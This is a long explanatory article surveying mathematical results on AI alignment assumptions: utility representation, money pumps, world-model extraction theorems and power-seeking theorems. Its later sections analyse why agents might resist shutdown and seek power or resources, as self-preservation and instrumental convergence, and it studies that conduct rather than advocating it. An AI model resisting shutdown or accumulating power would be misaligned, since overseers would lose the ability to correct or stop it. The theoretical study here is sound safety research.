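# Mathematical proofs about the assumptions behind AI alignment, and whether they can yield usable safety guarantees

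## What does it mean to prove something about alignment?

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems do what people want. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it broadly in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*: the AI should do as people intend, cause no harmful side effects and stay under human control. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses the narrower question of how to create agents whose behaviour matches their user's intentions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserve the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

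Most writing on AI alignment argues in ordinary language, but a smaller group of researchers states the claims as mathematics. They replace words like "agent", "goal" and "harm" with defined objects, list conditions, and derive a conclusion. If the conclusion is that a system has some safety property, with certainty or with a stated probability, the result is a formal guarantee. The proof establishes only that the conclusion follows from the conditions. The claim that a particular machine meets those conditions is called the bridging assumption, and it has to be justified separately.

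People use such theorems to clarify arguments and to certify systems. Clarifying an argument is less demanding. If someone claims that capable AI will seek power, a theorem can show which conditions the claim depends on, even if no machine ever meets them exactly. Certifying a system means giving people grounds to rely on it, so the bridging assumption matters as much as the proof.

### Agents, policies and regret

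In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, and transition probabilities. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world got there. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and developers use those numbers to train or score the agent.

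Suppose a robot is cleaning a room with a vase in it. The room can be dirty, clean, or littered with pieces of the broken vase. The robot gets two turns, and on each it can clean carefully or fast. Careful cleaning works 50% of the time and otherwise leaves the room dirty. Fast cleaning works 90% of the time and otherwise breaks the vase. The job ends as soon as the room is clean or the vase breaks. The manufacturer trains the robot with a reward of 10 for a clean room and 0 for any other outcome. The owner also values a clean room at 10, but values a broken vase at −100.

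A policy is a rule, possibly random, that fixes what the agent does given what it has observed. Three are worth comparing here:

| Policy | Chance of a clean room | Chance of a broken vase | Expected reward | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on both turns | 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fast at once | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| Careful first, then fast if still dirty | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

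In the last row, careful cleaning succeeds half the time, and fast cleaning succeeds in nine tenths of the remaining cases, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy in the comparison. The careful-then-fast policy has zero regret under the manufacturer's reward function, and the cautious policy has a regret of 2. The cautious policy is best by the owner's numbers, which give careful-then-fast a regret of 3. So proving that a training method drives regret to zero on the manufacturer's reward function would prove that it produces a robot that breaks the vase one time in twenty.

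The owner's numbers are a utility function. They assign values to outcomes, so we can describe a person's or a machine's choices as maximising expected value. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, Levine (2026) warns against the common mistake of treating an agent's reward function as its utility function. An agent trained on a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own aim, especially once it leaves its training environment. There may then be three different functions: what the owner wants, what the manufacturer rewards, and what the finished robot ends up pursuing.

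The robot in the example sees the whole state of its room. Levine works in a more general setting, where the agent gets only noisy, partial observations and its policy depends on its past observations and actions. Such an agent needs a world model, which for Levine describes how hidden states produce observations and how actions change those states. The world model can be wrong even when the goal is fine. In Levine's example, a pizza drone sets the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

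### The assumptions under study

Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and arguments that some method will keep it safe, rest on background assumptions: general claims about machines, people or the world that the argument needs and often leaves unstated. Theorists have gone after these in particular:

- A capable agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Levine gives a common reason for believing it: an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer, so competition may weed it out.
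- An agent that copes across many different situations must have a model of its world.
- Almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and to resist shutdown. Soares and Fallenstein start from this, following an argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008.
- An observer can work out what someone wants by watching what they do. In its bare form this is false. As Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many different pairings of a goal with a world model.
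- Designers can build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off.
- People can supervise systems more intelligent than they are.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to situations nobody tested.
- Whatever a neural network does has an explanation, and researchers can find it.

When stated precisely, the assumptions behind AI alignment rarely prove simply true or false. Theorems usually show that an assumption holds under certain conditions, and researchers then debate whether those conditions are realistic.

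### How the work goes, and where it began

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, describes the working method under the heading "behavior alignment theory". Researchers form a hypothesis about the properties powerful agents will have. They try to prove under what conditions it holds, and test it where they can. Then they design training environments that lead to better properties.

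Suppose the hypothesis is that agents resist shutdown. A theorem might link this resistance to some feature of the reward function. Experimenters could then train small agents with and without that feature and count how often each group avoids the off switch. If theory and experiment agreed, developers would have a reason to leave the feature out. The hypothesis is hard to test, though, because it is about powerful systems and experimenters can only use the systems available to them.

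Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that testing alone would not be enough, citing a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A system smarter than its designers would presumably find many more such solutions. In addition to tests, Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system should solve and exactly why a particular practical system should be expected to solve it. Work on the first question could start at once, but the second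 could not be answered until practical smarter-than-human systems existed.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised solution that searches the tree of possible continuations and works backwards. Nobody can build the full tree, but it is hard to justify confidence in a practical chess heuristic without the idea of one. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has often come before theory, but held that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can put lives at risk. Critics of this kind of work dispute that claim.

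The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published the agenda in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction), idealised decision theory, logical uncertainty (doubt about consequences of one's knowledge that one has not yet worked out), self-improving agents that must reason about their successors, realistic world models, and the learning of values. Most of these are questions about agents that somebody designs, whereas machine learning produces systems by training them. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced a second agenda, on learning systems, which was to take about half of its research time. The older agenda was named "Agent Foundations" that summer to distinguish it from the new one. Levine's survey of September 2026 still includes two parts of the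 older agenda, logical uncertainty and programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other.

The field is still small. Arb Research's estimates for 2025 are rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the orders of magnitude are informative. They put behaviour alignment theory at one to ten full-time researchers and work on asymptotic guarantees at five to ten, compared with more than 500 for adjusting models by optimising their output. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications to a conference on the mathematics of agency, planned for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to calculate what a neural network will do from its internal structure, lists five full-time researchers, including its founder Paul Christiano, who returned to run it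 in 2026.

Much larger sums have begun to arrive. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. At its launch, Sequent said it would be the large, theory-focused organisation that alignment lacked, and it planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Now called Resolution, it has a grant of $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on its need for computing power (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). UK AISI's own programme, the Alignment Project, has raised £27 million and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. It supports mathematics and learning theory among other fields, though by no means all the projects are theoretical.

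### Kinds of result

Five kinds of result recur in this work. All but the mechanistic estimate are theorems.

| Kind of result | What it promises | What must be true for it to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Representation theorem | Any agent that obeys certain axioms behaves as if it had a certain form, for instance as an expected-utility maximiser | The agent's preferences obey the axioms |
| Impossibility theorem | No method of a stated kind can do a stated task in all cases | The real task and the real methods belong to the kinds in the theorem |
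| Bound relative to a model | The chance of harm, or the regret, stays below a stated number | The world matches the model, and the specification covers the harms that matter |
| Asymptotic guarantee | A property holds once a process has enough data, training or computing power | Training behaves as the theorem assumes, and the actual resources are large enough |
| Mechanistic estimate | A prediction of a network's behaviour, calculated from its internal structure | The network's behaviour has a good explanation, and the search finds it |

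Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Offering an agent choices can reveal circular preferences, which would violate an axiom. "Large enough" is harder to check, because a theorem about the limit need not include a figure for how much data is enough. Sequent acknowledges that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that learn from rewards) but not for neural networks, and its researchers do not aim to prove any for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can, accepting that the assumptions may never strictly hold.

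An impossibility theorem may show that no method works in all cases, but a method could still work in the cases people actually meet. It is unclear whether anyone can produce mechanistic estimates for large networks at all. Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman across the board makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

### When the model is wrong

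Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot believe that fast cleaning breaks the vase 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the room clean. In that world model, the careful-then-fast policy is best for the owner, worth 9.45 against 7.5 for caution, and the designers can correctly prove this. But in the real room the breakage rate is 10%, and the policy is worth 4.5. A smaller error would have done no damage, because the policy stays best as long as the true rate is below 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The bridging assumption is that the real room's rate is in that range, which the proof does not show.

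For guarantees about probabilities, a short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let M stand for "the model is right", meaning that the conditions of the theorem hold closely enough for its conclusion to apply. Harm occurs either with M true or with M false, so

P(harm) = P(harm | M) × P(M) + P(harm | not M) × P(not M).

No probability is greater than 1. Putting 1 in place of P(M) in the first term, and in place of P(harm | not M) in the second, can only make the right-hand side larger. That leaves

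P(harm) ≤ P(harm given the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

A proof bounds the first term. Suppose a system will take a million actions, and its developers have proved, within the model, that each has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one action causes harm is then at most the sum of the individual chances, 1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001, whether or not the failures are independent. If there is also a 5% chance that the model is wrong, the bound rises to 0.051.

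Nearly all of that bound comes from doubt about the model. If the developers strengthen the proof a thousandfold, to one in a trillion per action, the bound falls only to 0.050001. Halving the doubt without changing the proof lowers it to 0.026. They also can't count on occasional bad actions averaging out, because a single mistake in the model can affect all million actions at once.

The figure of 0.051 is an upper bound because it assumes that harm follows whenever the model is wrong. If harm followed in only a tenth of those cases, the total would be about 0.006. But that tenth is a claim about what happens outside the model, and it needs its own evidence. The 5% needs evidence too, which might be measurements, a record of similar models holding up in use, or, in the worst case, somebody's judgment.

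The words "the model is right" in the inequality also cover a good deal that is left unstated. Levine describes a hypothetical AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and must either give a proof that a computer can check or answer "unknown". Few cases could suit formal methods better, yet the tool can still return a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician meant, because of a gap in the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do. No proof-checker will catch this, because the proof itself is correct. For a safety guarantee, M therefore has to include the claim that "harm" in the theorem covers the harms people care about. A theorem that counted only a dirty room as harm would omit the vase, as the manufacturer's reward function for the cleaning robot did.

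## Must a capable agent have a utility function and a model of the world?

The usual reason for thinking that a capable agent must have a utility function starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. When the cleaning robot cleans fast, for instance, its owner faces a lottery with a 90% chance of a clean room and a 10% chance of a broken vase. The theorem has four axioms:

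- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.
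- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a gamble with chance p of X to a gamble with the same chance of Y, so long as both gambles otherwise give the same third thing.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u, giving each outcome ω a number, such that for all lotteries L and M

the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

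Here L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under L, so each sum is an expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

Utilities get their meaning from choices between gambles. The robot's owner values a clean room at 10, a dirty one at 0 and a broken vase at −100. A gamble with chance p of a clean room, and a broken vase otherwise, is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) to the owner, which is zero when p = 10/11. So the −100 means that the owner would rather leave the room dirty than accept a risk to the vase of more than 1 in 11. The theorem requires only that the owner's choices fit these values, so the owner need not calculate anything.

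### The argument from exploitation

The standard argument for expecting a machine to obey the axioms is that it will lose things it values if it breaks them. Suppose a program buys and swaps train tickets for a traveller, and prefers whichever ticket is better on two of three criteria: speed, comfort and reliability.

| Ticket | Speed | Comfort | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
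| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

This sensible-looking rule makes the program prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. If the program holds ticket A and will pay €1 to swap its ticket for one it prefers, a dealer can trade it B, then C, then A again. The program then has its original ticket and is €3 poorer, and a hundred rounds cost it €300. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

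Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument from money pumps to expected utility. Its main premises are that any agent that violates an axiom can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss, and that advanced AI will not be exploitable by such trades, because developers will work hard to make these systems competent and exploitable preferences get in the way of competence. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then implies that the systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Bales adds the premise that knowing this helps us predict what they will do, since the conclusion would otherwise have little use.

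Selection can work even if nobody notices the problem, because firms whose ticket programs run in circles lose money and replace the programs. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, uses an explicit objective. That is a reason to expect the agents to be somewhat consistent, though not necessarily in pursuing that objective.

In Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Bales rejects every step. The most straightforward failure is continuity, for which Bales finds no exploitation argument in the literature. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C violates continuity if it will never give up B for a gamble with any risk of C, however small. With one further mild assumption, this agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. That may be odd, but the agent gets something for each penny, so it isn't guaranteed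 a loss. Bales is sceptical of the possible reply that advanced AI will avoid this kind of trade too, since it would be odd to call such an agent incompetent if C is a catastrophe.

### Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid exploitation?

*There are no coherence theorems*, posted in 2023 by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (as EJT), makes a more basic objection. People who write about AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", meaning theorems showing that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. (A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about, and better in none.) Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none establishes this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention trades or losses. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses,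 but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Completeness matters most here. An agent can violate it by lacking a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

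There is also a money pump for preferential gaps. The agent starts with the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose a dollar, but it doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers to that option. An agent that has given up the egg would then keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. The result is also useful for design, because some researchers want to build agents with preferential gaps so that they will not resist shutdown.

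Defenders have replied that the theorems are real and apply to agents that meet their conditions. This doesn't answer the objection, because the question was whether capable agents must meet those conditions. Defenders have also asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. This request is fairer, because Thornley shows that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, but not that training will produce such agents.

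Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. The trades involving the egg and the album show how it could succeed for that aim alone. An agent that has a gap in its preferences and follows Thornley's policy ends up with the egg or the album, and so does an agent that is indifferent between them. To tell the two agents apart, an observer has to offer the album and the cheaper egg to an agent that has not turned anything down. The indifferent agent always takes the album, while the agent with the gap may take either.

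### What does having a utility function rule out?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to every complete history of the world in which the agent always acts as its policy prescribes, and 0 to all other histories. The ticket program that pays to go round the circle maximises a function built this way. So does a robot that twitches at random intervals, if the function is based on a record of its twitches.

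Shah's point and Thornley's can both be right, because they use different definitions of an outcome. If an outcome is the ticket and money the program ends up with, going round the circle is a loss. If an outcome is the whole history, including the swaps, going round the circle isn't inconsistent. The claim that an AI will maximise expected utility predicts something only if it specifies what the utility depends on. Money pumps can't establish that, because they already assume that the agent cares about money or tickets and not about swapping for its own sake.

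Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim against Shah. She takes "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence considerations push agents toward such behaviour even if they do not entail it. This seems a better account of what selection can do. The strength of the push and the outcomes it favours are empirical matters that depend on how developers train and use the systems.

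The direct test would be to offer a language model many pairs of options and count how often its choices are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) remark in *General agents contain world models* that current agents do not satisfy the axioms. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a related but different property, how steadily a model pursues a goal it has been given. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through 300 text mazes one step at a time, ten times each. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features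 of the layout.

However, unneeded keys sometimes distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were steps towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without the key.

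This model's choices could fit either maximising a utility function that gives keys a small value or pursuing only the goal and making mistakes around keys. This is a practical example of Shah's difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B is also much smaller than the strongest current models, so we can infer little about those models from these percentages.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

The second assumption, that capable agents need a model of the world, also has a famous theorem behind it that proves less than people thought. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function can be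 trivial. For example, a regulator that must keep a lamp dark can press "off" in every state, so its behaviour carries no information about the state.

The term "world model" is also ambiguous. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and even a bare policy can be seen as containing an implicit model. The theorems below use narrower definitions and concern what an observer could calculate about the world from the agent's choices.

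Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, consider causal models. A causal model lists which variables directly influence which others, and how probable each variable's values are given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts the effect of an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable from outside. In Levine's example, smoke is evidence of fire, but turning on a smoke machine does not make a fire more likely.

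The theorem is about an agent that is told of each intervention, or change to its environment, before it chooses a policy. Suppose its regret is at most δ under every local intervention, meaning one that resets a variable without using the values of the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions. Then for almost all decision problems of the kind covered, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The only exceptions are problems with finely tuned coincidences, such as two effects that cancel exactly. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

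The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. Levine illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments. To put numbers on this, suppose an infection is either type 0 or type 1. Treatment A always cures type 0 and never type 1, and treatment B does the reverse. The agent scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. We want to know the probability p that a patient has type 1 after taking a certain earlier drug, but we can observe only which treatment the agent picks.

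We set up a mixture and tell the agent about it. With probability q, the patient takes the earlier drug and the infection develops naturally; with probability 1 − q, we force the infection to be of type 0. Treatment B then cures with probability qp and treatment A with probability 1 − qp. These are equal when qp = 1/2, so as we raise q from 0, an optimal agent switches from A to B at q = 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

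We can repeat this for patients who have not taken the drug. If the agent now switches at about 0.833, the chance of type 1 without the drug is 0.6. Since the drug changes the chance, it must be a cause of the infection's type. Now suppose we don't intervene on who takes the drug, and the switch implies an overall chance of 0.65. Then a quarter of patients must be taking it, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. This last step assumes, as the theorem does, that the model includes every common cause of its variables. We inferred all of this by watching only how the agent chooses between A and B.

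The switch point is less exact when the agent is imperfect. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may prescribe either treatment whenever their cure rates differ by 0.05 or less, so our estimate of p could be anywhere between about 0.76 and 0.84.

The conditions are strict. The observer must know the utility function, because behaviour alone does not determine both the goal and the model. The observer must also know the list of variables, be able to impose all the interventions, and get exact answers to unlimited queries. Levine lists the version with a limited number of noisy answers as an open problem. The agent's decision must also not affect the variables that feed into its utility. This holds for prediction and classification but not for a robot whose actions change the room it works in, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

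### Agents that pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues does cover agents that act on their world. The environment stays the same, and it is the goals that vary. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent can see the whole state. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then fixes an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

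|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here the observer only needs to give the agent goals and watch its first move. Suppose fast cleaning breaks the vase 10% of the time, and someone replaces the vase and dirties the room again after each attempt. We give the robot an either-or goal: clean fast 100 times and break at most r vases, or clean fast 100 times and break more than r. It must commit to one option with its first action, say turning left for "at most" and right for "more than". With r = 9, the chance of breaking more than nine vases is about 55%, so a good agent turns right. With r = 10, the chance of breaking at most ten is about 58%, so it turns left. Because the agent switches at 10 out of 100, we estimate the breakage rate at 10%. An agent with a δ of 0.2 may already turn left at r = 9, since the 45% chance of success from turning left is more than 0.8 times the 55% chance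 from turning right.

For P = 0.1, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.045. With δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to do only a tenth as well as possible, the bound rises to 0.13, but it falls to 0.013 if the agent can manage goals of depth 10,001. Long goals therefore require accuracy even from agents that usually fail. However, Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be met in the next step, even an optimal policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

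Two features of the theorem weaken its value for safety. First, its guarantee may not cover rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with treating the event as impossible. Second, the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is why somebody had to keep replacing the vase. It therefore doesn't apply to a world in which broken things stay broken, even though irreversible harms are the ones people most want a model to get right.

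The range of goals also matters a lot. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the information in an optimal policy for a single reward function at n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of such an environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

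Richens and colleagues tried their method on agents in randomly generated environments of this size. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank at about the rate in the bound as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging evidence that the method tolerates violations of the condition, at least in very small worlds.

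### Tests and extensions from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. For δ below one half, the error in the recovered probabilities still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper also shows that if the agent is deterministic and does see the whole state, much simpler goals, each offering only two alternatives, are enough to recover the probabilities, and the error shrinks faster.

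Cifuentes points out that when the theorem is extended to hidden states, an agent can satisfy it even in a world where all states look alike to the agent. The agent only has to choose the right first action and then move at random, because random movement will eventually visit every state and there is no penalty for taking a long time. All its knowledge is in the first choice, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the hidden states, and it might also fail if there is a penalty for delay. Since most real tasks have deadlines, the theorem is less persuasive as an account of what ordinary competence requires.

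Another objection is that no real agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for agents whose policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is optimal, for any δ below 1 it does worse than the bound allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. In their experiment, with goals of depth 100, this guarantees an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the formula of Richens and colleagues.

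They also tested whether the certificates predict behaviour. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. However, the certification step requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to compare with the agent's choices. Auditors can therefore use it to check an agent in a simulator or a well-measured environment, but not to learn facts about the world that they don't already have.

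### Is the model inside the agent?

These theorems establish that an observer could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores those probabilities or plans with them. For example, a robot could contain only a table of first moves for the vase question, which has it turn right for r from 0 to 9 and left for 10 and above. Anyone could read the 10% breakage rate off the table, but no part of the robot represents that rate. Levine has the same reservation about the causal theorem, and Richens and colleagues say that they prove nothing about how an agent uses its model.

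A table covering all goals would be impossibly large, since the number of possible goals grows very quickly as they get deeper. It is reasonable to guess that a compact network that handles many of them has stored something closer to the probabilities themselves. But that guess relies on an argument about compression and training that is not part of the theorems.

Looking inside the network gives more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a small language model, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, had an internal representation of the board. When the experimenters altered the representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Arghal and colleagues studied their maze-walking model with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact off a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of where the model and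 its goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in text, the spatial information faded and information about the next move became sharper. Richens and colleagues observe that because researchers train probes on the facts they are looking for, it can be unclear how much of a recovered map is in the network and how much is in the probe.

In all these theorems the observer supplies the list of states or variables, and the extraction only fills in the numbers, but an agent might divide up the world quite differently. Levine describes a first answer to this problem from John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study "natural latents". A latent is a variable that isn't observed directly but helps explain what is, as temperature explains the readings of many thermometers. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which two models that make the same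 predictions must have latents that translate into each other, and the result still applies when the conditions hold only approximately. An AI that meets these conditions and predicts the world as we do has concepts we could in principle map onto ours, but if the conditions fail, its model could be accurate and still be unreadable to us.

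## Do theorems show that capable agents will seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. The usual candidates include survival, resources, information and keeping one's options open, which many writers group together as forms of power. For example, a robot that has been destroyed can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so either goal gives it a reason to survive.

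The argument from this thesis to a catastrophe caused by AI needs three separate claims:

- Power is useful for most goals.
- Training will produce systems that have such goals and act on them.
- Their pursuit of power will end in catastrophe.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends three similar claims. Theorists have proved only that power is useful for most goals, and their proofs depend on how they define power and count goals.

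### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) fix an environment, let the reward function vary, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it switches itself off for good. If it turns right, it enters a hall, from which it can go to the kitchen, the study or the garage, where it must then stay. Turning left therefore leads to one final outcome, while turning right can lead to any of three. Suppose also that only the robot's long-run average reward counts, so the rewards at the fork and in the hall don't matter.

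If a reward function gives 8 for being off, 5 for the kitchen, 2 for the study and 0 for the garage, the robot turns left. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for any of the three rooms, it turns right. So each reward function that favours the left has three variants that favour the right. These variants are different because each gives the 8 to a different room, and undoing the swap always recovers the original.

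There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers to four outcomes. In six, the highest number is on "off", and in the other 18 it is on a room, so turning right is optimal for three quarters of the assignments, whatever the four numbers are. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, all 24 orderings are equally likely, and turning right is optimal with probability 3/4.

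The general theorem compares two actions, a and b. Suppose everything the agent can do after b has a counterpart among what it can do after a, once we swap the labels of some pairs of states. Suppose also the agent can reach those states only through a or b. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour a over b as favour b over a. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that maximise average reward: they tend not to end up in any particular state if they could stay in others. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most reward functions in those models favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

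To connect options with power, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ], where E averages over reward functions R from D.

V\*(s, γ) is the largest expected total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, if each further step multiplies the reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward at s, which the agent can't change because it is already there. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the mean of one draw. The hall has a power of 3/4, the mean of the largest of three draws. (With uniform rewards, this happens to equal the probability that turning right is optimal.) An action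 seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging over many goals, most of which the agent doesn't have, so seeking power isn't optimal by definition. This answers an objection that Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes from "Instrumental Divergence" by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that if power means being able to pursue your own ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the more powerful position usually isn't the best one to head for. One position offers three outcomes, and another offers only two of them but reaches them sooner. With uniform rewards, their powers are 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. Yet heading for the more powerful position is optimal with a probability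 of only 1/3, because it is optimal only when the extra outcome is the best of the three.

### Agents that are not optimal

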